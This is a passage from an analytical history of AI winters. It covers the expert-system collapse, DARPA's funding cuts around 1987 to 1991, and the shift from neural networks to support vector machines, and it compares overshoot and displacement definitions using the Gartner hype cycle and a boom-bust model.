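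Rules also survived under other names. According to Harmon, several of the old companies looked for a new purpose during the 1990s and found one in "business rules". Their customers, mostly banks and government agencies, wanted computers to apply procedures that already existed in manuals. Wells Fargo at one point had about 300 people working on such rules. Encoding written procedures was far easier than interviewing experts about knowledge they had never put into words, but it left out most of what had made expert systems exciting.

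Within AI research, the leading alternative around 1990 was case-based reasoning, in which a program stores past problems with their solutions, finds the case most similar to a new problem, and adapts the old solution. Lockheed used it for Clavier, a program that helped arrange parts in a large oven. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, explains that the company's specialists had no general rules but could remember which arrangements had worked. Clavier saved Lockheed thousands of dollars a month, a useful sum, but far less than DEC claimed for XCON. Case-based reasoning also became popular after the market for expert systems began to weaken, so it probably attracted researchers already looking for something new. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in *Communications of the ACM*, places the field's larger shift, to probability and large data sets, during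 the winter itself.

Nothing replaced many of the expert systems that companies had planned. Doctors, for example, went on diagnosing patients themselves. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that did it well would not have saved much time. As with machine translation in 1966, counting the doctor as a superior alternative would make almost any disappointing program a case of displacement.

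So the weaker displacement definition fails here unless the database companies count as the rival, but they were taking over the technique, not offering a better one. The overshoot definition fits well, and it can be tested against a fairly specific promise. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions, but XCON began with about that many and ended up with thousands.

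### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Public money had helped to fuel the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason with logic, process many steps at once and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States to present it as an economic threat. The project ended in 1992 without a commercial success. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people needed its special machines, as had happened with the Symbolics 3600.

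The American response, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, began in 1983 and cost about $1 billion over ten years. Its planners drew it as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would allow faster parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. Those computers would run vision, speech and reasoning programs to control three military systems at the top: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles.

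DARPA's officials disagreed about whether to promise the applications at the top of the pyramid. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought research was too uncertain for anyone to name its applications in advance. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name them, and he succeeded in selling the programme to Washington. In Hans Moravec's account, researchers in the 1970s exaggerated to win contracts, and Cooper was under similar pressure to persuade Congress.

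This mattered because, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI's growth relied largely on public money, and DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department supplied most of the federal share.

### Schwartz's cuts

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes his view that the agency should fund technology that already had momentum, as a surfer chooses a wave, and should not push technology that lacked it. He did not think AI was the next wave.

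Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle, but he objected that its methods worked on small problems and failed on large ones, that computers were still too slow, and that the basic ideas needed more work. He argued that more money would not produce the missing ideas, just as Chinese emperors could not save their children by paying for the best doctors when nobody understood the diseases. He also compared the search for AI to rowing to the moon, which is impossible however many people row.

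Schwartz visited laboratories to ask researchers what they had achieved. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a half-hour presentation with measurements of their progress in speech, language and navigation. Schwartz said he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas". Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

Roland and Shiman's figures show how much he cut:

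| DARPA budget | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI and robotics | $47 million (1987) | Under $31 million (1989) | Down by at least 34 percent |
| Expert systems | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (planned for 1990) | Down 42 percent |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $132 million (1988) | Under $100 million (1990) | Down by at least 24 percent |
| Development of parallel machines | About $20 million (1987) | About $20 million (1989) | Roughly flat |

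These cuts were serious, but AI and robotics lost less than half their funding, and the low point was brief. Robert Simpson, one of the agency's AI managers, compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or in prototype. The list did not impress Schwartz, but it persuaded Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, to restore much of the funding for basic AI research in 1991.

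Schwartz also cut selectively, ending the autonomous land vehicle but raising spending on speech recognition and on Carnegie Mellon's robot vehicle, NavLab. Both increases turned out to be good choices, since speech recognition soon became practical and work on NavLab contributed to later self-driving cars.

### Was parallel computing a superior alternative?

Schwartz moved money from AI and its applications to software for parallel computers, which he thought held more promise than anything else in the programme. But parallel computers do not do the same job as AI programs, so the shift did not replace AI with a better technique.

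Parallel computing was closer to a complement to AI than a replacement for it. The original plan funded fast computers so that AI programs could run on them, and Schwartz named slow computers as one of AI's main obstacles. He kept investing in the lower levels of the pyramid because he thought the level above was not ready. He could make that judgment about timing without anyone having found a better way to build intelligent programs.

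Some of AI's money went to software for parallel computers, but some was probably cut altogether. The budget for developing parallel machines stayed at about $20 million, although its manager, Stephen Squires, said he needed $32 million for his programme. Spending on Strategic Computing as a whole was falling, partly because Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit.

Schwartz's support for neural networks and machine learning is a better example of displacement. Both were alternative approaches to AI, and he chose them because he wanted new ideas. But the programmes were small and unproven, and total AI spending fell even with them included, so they displaced at most some expert-system research.

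Still, Schwartz's metaphor suggests a weaker version of displacement that its defenders could adopt. An official with a fixed budget may tolerate a disappointing project for years, until someone proposes a more attractive use for the money, even one that does a different job. This describes DARPA reasonably well, but it reduces displacement to ordinary competition for funds, which is always present and so would give little warning of a winter.

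### Hendler's three conditions

Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, blamed the 1980s winter on delayed funding cuts, neglected successes and cheap hardware.

The delayed effect of funding cuts is the least convincing explanation. If the cuts came between 1970 and 1976 and took five to ten years to have an effect, the damage should have appeared between 1975 and 1986, but for most of the second half of that period AI was booming and DARPA was spending heavily. Hendler also explains the American cuts by quoting the Lighthill report, although the report was British and the American cuts had other main causes. A more modest version of the argument might work. If the cuts of the 1970s reduced basic research, there would have been fewer new ideas by 1987, which was Schwartz's complaint. But nobody has shown that the cuts and the lack of new ideas are connected.

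Researchers distanced themselves from expert systems. Senator counted papers at the main American AI conference and found eight in 1980 with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. In 1989 the organisers set up a separate conference for programs already in use, and over the next several years expert systems disappeared from paper titles at the main conference. This may have hurt the field's reputation, because its successes no longer looked like AI. But the separation came after the market had started to weaken, so it can't have caused the initial decline. It was probably partly a reaction to that decline, since companies also dropped the name "AI" after the crash to avoid association with it.

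Cheap hardware arrived at the right time to explain the collapse, and it certainly ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but it is less clear how it could have hurt anyone else. Wilson, summarizing Hendler's argument, mentions that cheap hardware upset the balance of power in research, presumably because a few rich laboratories were no longer the only ones with good equipment. Cheap computers should have helped companies that sold expert-system software, since far more customers could now afford to run it, but most of those customers still did not want it.

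### Answers for each market

Haigh writes that McDermott's worst case from the 1984 panel came true "just as described". This is a little too strong, because DARPA restored part of its AI budget and some of the companies found other work. Inference, for example, moved into customer service software, went public and lasted until another company bought it in 1999. But Haigh is right that the decline was long and broad, and his case for a winter is much stronger here than for the 1970s.

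| Question | Lisp machines | Expert-system software | DARPA's AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did promises exceed results? | Not by much; the machines worked, but their makers overestimated how long their lead would last | Yes; the rule bases grew far larger than promised and cost more to maintain | Yes; the planned military systems mostly did not work |
| What money fell? | Sales by Symbolics, from a peak of about $114 million in 1986 | Sales by the specialist companies; no reliable total | AI and robotics, by at least 34 percent from 1987 to 1989 |
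| Was there a superior alternative, and did money and people move to it? | Yes, general workstations | Partly; databases absorbed simple rules, but many planned systems had no replacement | No; some money moved to parallel computing, which does a different job |
| Did the abandoned technique return? | No | Yes, on a smaller scale, as business rules | Yes; much of the basic funding returned in 1991 |

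The return of rules did not bring back the knowledge the original companies had collected. Peter Hart co-founded Syntelligence, which built expert systems for financial risk managers. During a break at the 2018 meeting, he told the historian Hansen Hsu that what Syntelligence had learned never reached the universities after the company was sold. No new generation of students studied it, and later developers had to rediscover much of it.

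## Neural networks and support vector machines, 1995 to 2012

Neural networks were still gaining supporters when the expert-system companies began to fail. Their second decline started in the mid-1990s, when many researchers moved to the support vector machine (SVM), a method of sorting examples into two groups. This decline is a good test of the displacement definition because researchers tried both techniques on the same handwritten digits and published the scores. The scores were much closer than the shift to SVMs would suggest, and it is not clear that neural network research lost much funding.

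### Why deep networks were hard to train

Backpropagation multiplies its error signal at every layer by a connection weight and by the slope of the unit's response curve. Most networks of the time used an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are all 1, a signal that follows one path back through ten layers shrinks to at most about a millionth of its original size (0.25¹⁰). The early layers then hardly learn. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

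Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* argues that larger weights do not fix vanishing gradients, because they push units towards the flat ends of the activation curve, where the slope is close to zero. Bigger training steps do not help either, since the early layers still learn far more slowly than the later ones. The paper covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their own outputs back in. Running one for 100 steps is much like sending a signal through 100 layers.

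In one of Hochreiter's experiments, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence and repeat it at the end. With a delay of four steps, a standard training method succeeded in up to 78 percent of trials. With ten steps it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences. Long short-term memory, a design that he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, uses special units to keep the error signal at a constant size. With a delay of 100 steps, it succeeded in every trial after about 5,000 sequences. So a partial solution to the problem existed while neural networks were still going out of fashion.

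The best image networks of the 1990s were limited more by a shortage of data and computing power than by having only a few layers. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* describes a series of networks that LeCun, Jackel and colleagues built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read handwritten digits. The largest, LeNet 5, took 20 days to train on a Sun workstation. The group estimated that five years earlier, training it would have taken several months and required more examples than they had. Their previous collection, taken from postcodes on American mail, contained only about 7,000 training digits.

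LeNet 5 was a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. If it learns to detect the end of a stroke in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. Sharing weights also reduces the number to learn. LeNet 5 had about 340,000 connections but only 60,000 separate weights.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, reported in 1998 that Minsky's objection that backpropagation could get stuck had turned out not to matter much in practice. But the paper called this "somewhat of a theoretical mystery", and researchers who wanted guarantees had reason to look for other methods.

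### How a support vector machine works

The rival came from the same laboratory. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, presented a method that draws a straight boundary between two groups of examples, as Rosenblatt's perceptron did. The perceptron stops at the first boundary that separates the groups. An SVM finds the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, around it. It does this by solving the following problem:

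minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that describes an example, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The weights w and the number b fix the boundary, where w·x + b = 0, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The condition keeps every example on its own side of the boundary and out of the strip around it. The edges of the strip are where w·x + b equals −1 and +1, so crossing from the first to the second raises w·x by 2. The shortest way across is in the direction of w, where each unit of distance raises w·x by ‖w‖. The margin, which is the width of the strip, is therefore 2/‖w‖, so the shortest w that meets the condition gives the widest strip.

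Take two points, (0,0) labelled −1 and (2,0) labelled +1. The conditions are:

- For (0,0): −b ≥ 1, so b is at most −1.
- For (2,0): 2w₁ + b ≥ 1, so w₁ is at least (1 − b)/2, which is at least 1.

The shortest w that satisfies both conditions is (1,0), with b = −1. The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, halfway between the points, and the margin is 2, the distance between them. The weights (2,0) with b = −1 also satisfy both conditions, but the boundary is then x₁ = 0.5 and the margin is 1.

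Adding a third point at (5,0), also labelled +1, would not change the boundary, because the point is well outside the strip. Only the examples on the edge of the strip, called "support vectors", determine the boundary. When the groups overlap, no boundary satisfies every condition, so Cortes and Vapnik allowed violations and added a penalty for them.

### What kernels add

A linear classifier cannot compute XOR unless the program adds a third input, the product x₁x₂. This product serves the same purpose as a hidden unit but requires no training.

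The difficulty is that there are too many products. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has about 33,000 features if the program includes products of two pixels, and about 10¹⁶ if it includes products of up to seven. Kernels get around this. An SVM never needs the features themselves, only the dot product of one example's features with another's, and a kernel is a formula that gives this number directly from the original inputs. A simple one for two inputs is

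K(u, v) = (u·v)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂²

which is the dot product of (u₁², √2u₁u₂, u₂²) with the corresponding list for v. If u is (1,2) and v is (3,1), then u·v is 5 and K is 25. Working through the longer lists gives 9 + 12 + 4, the same answer. For products of seven pixels, the program still needs only one ordinary dot product, which it then raises to the seventh power.

When Cortes and Vapnik went from products of two pixels to products of seven, the error rate on new postal digits stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 percent, although so many features might have led the program to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. They argued that the expected error depends on the share of training examples that become support vectors, not on the number of features. In their experiments this share was below 3 percent.

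SVMs also appealed to researchers because the training problem has a single best solution. The function being minimized is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill always reaches the bottom. Two laboratories using the same data, kernel and penalty will get the same boundary. The result of training a neural network depends on the random starting weights, the number of units and the size of the steps. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt warned in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that a faulty implementation sometimes gives reasonable results, so mistakes in the program can go unnoticed. They thought that neural network research had slowed because people believed training required "arcane black magic".

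The program is guaranteed to find the best boundary only for a particular kernel and penalty, which someone still has to choose by trial and error.

### The scores on handwritten digits

The postal data had about 2,000 test digits. The Bell Labs group later assembled a larger set, MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the best error rates for each kind of program. In an "ordinary" network here, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

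| Source and data | Ordinary network | Convolutional network | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Vapnik, 1995, postal digits | 6.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1995, MNIST | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier results listed by Simard and colleagues, MNIST | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' own results, 2003, MNIST | 0.7% | 0.4% | None |

The lead changed several times. The SVM beat the convolutional network on the postal data by only about 18 digits. On MNIST, the 0.7 percent error rate for 1995 came from three combined networks trained with extra, slightly distorted copies of the digits. LeNet 4, a single network trained without the extra copies, tied with the SVM at 1.1 percent.

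SVM researchers then found their own way to use distorted copies. In a "virtual" SVM, the program finds the support vectors, makes shifted copies of them and trains again, so it learns to ignore small shifts. DeCoste and Schölkopf claimed the lowest error yet reported on MNIST in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (2002). The following year, Simard and colleagues regained the record for neural networks by bending the training digits at random to imitate the unsteadiness of a writer's hand.

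In 1995 the neural networks also ran much faster and used much less memory. LeNet 5 took 0.04 seconds to read a digit and needed about a quarter of a megabyte, while the SVM took 2 seconds and needed 11 megabytes. The SVM took 10 days to train and LeNet 5 took 20, but LeCun and colleagues pointed out that training time matters little to the customer.

So SVMs were not clearly superior for reading handwriting. Until 2003 they did beat ordinary networks, which most researchers would have used. Convolutional networks had not caught on with engineers, which Simard and colleagues attributed to how complicated they were to program. An SVM also made no use of how pixels were arranged, and would have scored just as well if they had been scrambled the same way in every image. That made it attractive for documents or medical records, where a convolutional network has no obvious advantage. A researcher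 with a new problem and a few thousand examples could reasonably conclude that an SVM would give better accuracy for the same effort.

In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs group, a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995. He lost because such networks were still in use in 2005. Yet Vapnik also co-wrote the 1995 comparison, which concludes that the advantage of neural networks "will become more striking" as databases grow.

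### The remark about the NIPS conference

Many accounts of this period say that the main neural network conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), had turned against neural networks by 2000. This claim comes from the opening paragraph of a 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues. They report that the NIPS organisers pointed out in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was "negatively correlated with acceptance". The correlation was positive for SVMs, Bayesian networks (Pearl's probabilistic networks) and variational methods, which approximate probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly.

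Simard and colleagues are credible witnesses. They were defending neural networks, but one of them, John Platt, had invented a popular way of training SVMs. Still, they were repeating what the organisers had said, and they give no number or reference. Their paper also doesn't show that reviewers rejected anything because of its title. Newcomers may have been submitting routine applications of backpropagation while the strongest groups had moved on to other methods. Some groups may just have chosen other titles.

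The remark is decent evidence that neural networks were unfashionable among specialists in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples. It is little evidence about whether they worked, because they were doing well in banks while losing standing at conferences. In 1996, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, NCR built the Bell Labs neural-network digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines. By 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a month in American banks. LeCun and colleagues wrote in the same year that a large proportion of commercial character-reading systems used neural networks.

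### What happened to the money

This period is hard to call a winter because there is little evidence that funding fell. There seem to be no yearly totals for spending on neural networks in these years, so no one can calculate a decline. Haigh says that neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, and that AI grants in general became harder to get after the expert-system crash, which hurt graduate students and postdocs, but he doesn't distinguish between techniques. AT&T split up in 1996 and divided Bell Labs between two of the new companies, which disrupted one of the best groups for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

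Some money also came back before any spectacular result justified it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, and DARPA started one called Deep Learning in 2009. That summer, according to Haigh, Hinton and two of his students worked with Microsoft on speech recognition. Within months they had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

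Machine learning as a whole was growing. Search engines, online shops and email providers were hiring people who could train programs to rank pages, recommend products and filter spam. NIPS began in 1987 as a meeting for neural network researchers, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference. SVM researchers presumably won some of the grants that might otherwise have gone to neural networks. If so, this was a slump in one technique while its field expanded, as in the 1960s, but this time the rival method also learned from examples.

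### The AI effect and the change of names

The records are also hard to interpret because researchers and companies kept changing what they called their work. One reason is the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a method AI once it works reliably. For example, few people who deposited a cheque in 1998 would have said that an AI had read it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that practical successes end up belonging to other subjects and leave AI with the unsolved problems.

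Researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" partly because the collapse of expert systems had discredited it. According to Haigh, neural network specialists also felt more comfortable outside AI organisations, which symbolic researchers still dominated. They preferred to call their work machine learning, big data or, later, deep learning. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

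Because of these changes, someone who counts only grants, papers or companies with "AI" in the description will miss much of the machine learning of the 1990s and 2000s, and will think the winter after 1987 was longer and deeper than it was. They will also overestimate the recovery, because work that had gone on for years as machine learning was relabelled as AI once the name became respectable again. Conference attendance had fully recovered by the early 2010s, according to Haigh, but by then the community was spread over about a dozen specialised meetings, some of them on neural networks or computer vision. Whether AI had recovered therefore depends partly on whether those meetings count as AI.

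### ImageNet in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle, after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team. The winning entry had trained on some extra images, but a version trained only on the supplied ones had an error rate of 16.4 percent.

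AlexNet resembled the digit readers of the 1990s, but it had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet 5. Its designers had answers to all three of the old difficulties:

- **Vanishing gradients.** Its hidden units gave zero for a negative total and passed a positive total on unchanged. The slope for a positive total is 1, so the curve itself no longer shrinks the error signal.
- **Data.** The training set was twenty times as large as MNIST, and the pictures were in colour and much more detailed.
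- **Computing.** Two graphics processors of the kind sold for video games trained the network in five or six days.

The winning teams of 2010 and 2011 had used SVMs without kernels, because kernels would have required comparing about 720 billion pairs among the 1.2 million images, which was impractical. They relied on features that specialists had designed by hand, whereas AlexNet learned its features from the images. The 1995 prediction about larger databases had come true, and within a couple of years nearly all the leading teams were using deep networks.

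### Two declines, but only one "winter"

| Question | Neural networks, about 1995 to 2012 | Support vector machines, after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Did promises exceed results? | To some extent; on handwriting the networks delivered | Not by much; Vapnik's bet was too confident |
| What money fell? | Research support was probably scarce; no reliable total | Unknown; money for machine learning rose |
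| Was there a superior alternative, and did money and people move to it? | For general use, arguably; for handwriting, no. Many researchers moved | Yes, for images and speech; they moved quickly |
| Did the abandoned technique return? | Yes, by 2012 | Not in image recognition; people still use it on small sets of data |

The overshoot definition does not explain the first decline very well. Neural networks had attracted hype in the late 1980s, but their best-known application was a success, and researchers switched to a method that was easier to use. The weaker displacement definition explains the decline better, as long as "superior" can mean easier to use.

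The stronger displacement definition has to count both declines as winters. Historians of neural networks often call the years before 2012 a winter, but hardly anyone says that SVMs had one afterwards, even though the better technique is much easier to identify in 2012. A defender of the definition could insist that SVMs did have a winter, and that statistical translation had one after 2016, but the word would then cover people who had learned a new method in a growing field.

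The difference in usage may have a simpler explanation. Neural networks came back, and the people who had stayed with them became famous and told the story of the lean years. If neural networks had not come back, the move to SVMs would probably be remembered as progress. If this explanation is right, whether a decline counts as a winter depends on what happens decades later, and nobody living through one could use the word with confidence. The SVM's inventors did not fare badly either. In 2014 Vapnik joined Facebook's AI laboratory, which Yann LeCun directed.

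## What each definition predicts, and how to measure it

A definition of an AI winter helps people living through a decline only if it leads to predictions they can check at the time, because they can't wait decades to find out whether the old technique comes back. The overshoot and displacement definitions lead to different predictions, though some are much easier to check than others.

### Predictions on five points

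| | Overshoot | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Spending grows faster than returns, and promised dates pass without results | A rival technique does better on real tasks, and users begin to switch |
| What shrinks | Most of the field, including approaches that work | One technique, with the tools and jobs that depend on it |
| Where money and people go | Out of AI | To the rival |
| Whether the old technique returns | Probably, because funders cut too much | Only in niches, unless conditions change in its favour |
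| What could prevent the winter | Smaller promises, slower spending, public money in bad years | Improving the old technique faster than its rival |

The overshoot definition predicts that good projects lose funding along with bad ones, because an investor who has lost money on one AI company often can't tell which others are sound and may avoid them all. It also predicts a recovery, since the surviving good projects eventually show results and someone notices that they are cheap. The replacement definition predicts that money moves to the better technique and the field does not shrink, because customers know what to drop and still want the job done.

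The prediction about money and people is the most useful, because the definitions contradict each other on it and the answer should appear within a few years. Job advertisements, grant titles and the methods chosen for new projects would show a transfer as it happened. But any count would have to allow for changes of name, such as the move from "artificial intelligence" to "machine learning" after the expert-system crash.

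Checking whether the old technique returns is a much weaker test, even for someone who can wait. The return of neural networks in 2012 seems to count against the displacement definition, but a defender can reply that more data and faster chips had changed which technique was better.

The definitions also lead to different advice. Researchers who fear an overshoot should promise less, and their funders should spend more slowly and save some money for bad years. None of this would have kept statistical translation from being replaced in 2016. Its specialists could have tried to improve it faster, or learned the new method, as most presumably did. Their funders had no reason to prevent the change, because it gave them better translations.

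### Checking the warning signs

One way to measure the gap between spending and returns is to work out how much revenue would justify the spending. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that the growth of AI would require $500 billion of new data centres a year. Companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to pay for them, and Bain expected the industry to fall short by $800 billion, or 40 percent.

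This figure is uncertain because it depends on Bain's assumption that companies need four dollars of revenue for every dollar they spend on data centres, and on its forecast of sales for products that were only a few years old. The gap could also close without a crash if companies built less. New railways had a similar gap before their passengers arrived, so a large gap does not by itself show that investors have made a mistake. A gap that keeps widening after the products have been on sale for years would be a better warning, though it would not show when investors will lose patience.

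An observer can detect displacement by comparing test scores, but should also count which techniques people choose for new projects, since many researchers moved to support vector machines even though the scores on handwritten digits were close. The warning time ranges from most of twenty years for statistical translation to a couple of years for deep networks in image recognition.

### The hype cycle

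The best-known model of a technology bust is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It is close to the overshoot definition, but with a happier ending. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe its main stages:

1. A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, usually before there is a usable product.
2. Publicity carries the technology to a "peak of inflated expectations", when almost nobody has adopted it.
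3. Early products disappoint, the press turns hostile, and the technology falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Many of the companies selling it fail or merge.
4. Better products and more experienced users bring it up a "slope of enlightenment".
5. It reaches a "plateau of productivity" when about 30 percent of its intended users have adopted it.

Most technologies take five to eight years to go through these stages, according to Linden and Fenn, though some take one or two decades.

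Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain that the hype cycle combines two curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rises and falls as people get excited and then disappointed. The other is an S-shaped curve of maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as the technique approaches its limits. With invented numbers, and t in years, the height of the combined curve might be

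V = 80e^(−(t − 2)²/2) + 50/(1 + e^(7 − t))

The first term is the expectations and the second is the maturity:

| Year | Expectations | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The peak comes almost entirely from expectations, and the recovery entirely from maturity. If the technique never matures, the second column stays at zero and the trough is permanent. So anyone who draws the full curve for a new technique has already assumed that it will work. In year 4, when an investor most needs to know whether it will, the model can't be used to find out.

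Linden and Fenn allow for many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but interest too few users. One example from 2003 was video on demand, which has since become an ordinary way to watch television. Others become "extinct" before they mature, typically because a competing technology emerges, as when digital high-definition television replaced the analogue kind. The model of overshoot therefore also includes displacement. It permits so many paths that it is hard to think of a technology whose history would count against it.

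### How good is the evidence for it?

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, and in the early stages they rely more on the amount of hype than on the technology's maturity. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined how Gartner had treated 46 energy technologies in its reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the results did not match its reports.

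It is unclear what the height of the curve measures. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, note that the vertical axis can stand for either expectations or visibility, and that different groups may expect different things. A technology can get heavy news coverage because people have high hopes for it or because it has just failed.

In 2024 The Economist extended an earlier analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, tracing technologies through decades of Gartner's charts. It found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many became widely used without these swings, and of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, published by Icon Ventures, concluded that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". The Economist and Icon Ventures both started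 from Gartner's own placements of technologies on the curve, so their analyses are not independent tests of it, but they undermine the idea that a trough normally leads to a recovery.

Expectations can also fall while investment rises. In June 2024 a Gartner report placed generative AI past the peak of inflated expectations on its hype cycle chart. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quotes the report's finding that investment had "reached a new high". Gartner (2026) still described AI investment as strong, although it expected companies to cancel over 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. If a winter requires a fall in funding, a trough on Gartner's chart is therefore not the same as a winter.

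The hype cycle is more useful when applied to separate techniques. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own curve, and the field's history as many of these curves overlaid. Software agents, programs that act for their users, have gone through the cycle more than once. In 1996 one researcher warned that companies in the information business might be committing "commercial hara-kiri" by not investing in agents. Three years later he and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high.

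Both definitions fit this picture. If one curve falls while another rises, people may see a transfer from one technique to the next and no winter for the field. If several fall together, the whole field declines. But a chart of past AI winters may still mislead. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined sixteen earlier illustrations of AI's summers and winters, rescaling them all to run from −10 to +10. The resulting chart shows how people have drawn AI's history, which may differ from what happened. The illustrations generally showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned the Semantic Web, an effort to make web pages readable by reasoning programs, though it produced a great deal of research in those years.

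### A bust caused by delay

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, offer the kind of mathematical model that the hype cycle lacks. For each technology they track four quantities: the supply x, the demand y, the investment z and the capacity u, which is the largest demand that the market could support. The quantities change according to four equations:

- Change in x = b × z − d × x
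- Change in y = r × y × (1 − y/u) − α × x × y
- Change in z = α × x × y − c × z
- Change in u = σ × max(0, Σyₖ − y)

Investment creates supply at the rate b, and existing supply wears out at the rate d. Demand grows at the rate r, more slowly as it approaches the market's capacity, and falls as sales satisfy it. The term α × x × y represents these sales, which also attract new investment. Old investment fades at the rate c. In the last equation, yₖ is the demand for each related technology. This demand expands the market's capacity for the original technology at a speed set by σ, much as the spread of smartphones created a market for apps.

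The bust comes from the time that investment takes to turn into supply. The table uses the paper's own rates (b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05, r = 0.01 and α = 0.005), a fixed capacity of 100 and two invented moments in a boom:

| | Demand | Supply | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the boom | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Change per unit of time | 0 | −0.025 | +0.20 |
| Near its end | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| Change per unit of time | −0.43 | +0.025 | −0.19 |

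Early on, many buyers want the product and few can get it. Investment grows by a fifth in one unit of time, but supply is still shrinking slightly, so nothing discourages investors from adding more. By the later moment, supply has caught up and demand is falling fast. Investors have begun to withdraw, but their earlier spending is still increasing supply. Supply then wears out, demand builds up again, and the cycle can restart.

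Whether it restarts depends on α, which sets how strongly sales attract investment. Roman and Bertolotti calculate that with a capacity of 100, supply dies out if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles after some early swings. Above about 0.005, it keeps swinging between boom and bust.

That upper threshold is inversely proportional to the market's capacity, so a market that becomes five times larger is unstable at an α of only about 0.001. This helps explain the results when the paper connects ten technologies, each linked to about five others. With α at 0.001, the network settles down if σ is also 0.001. If σ is 0.005, related technologies expand each other's markets quickly, and demand goes through irregular booms and busts that tend to get larger until it collapses to zero. Two runs that start with almost identical demand soon diverge, so even an accurate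 version of this model could not predict the date of a crash far in advance.

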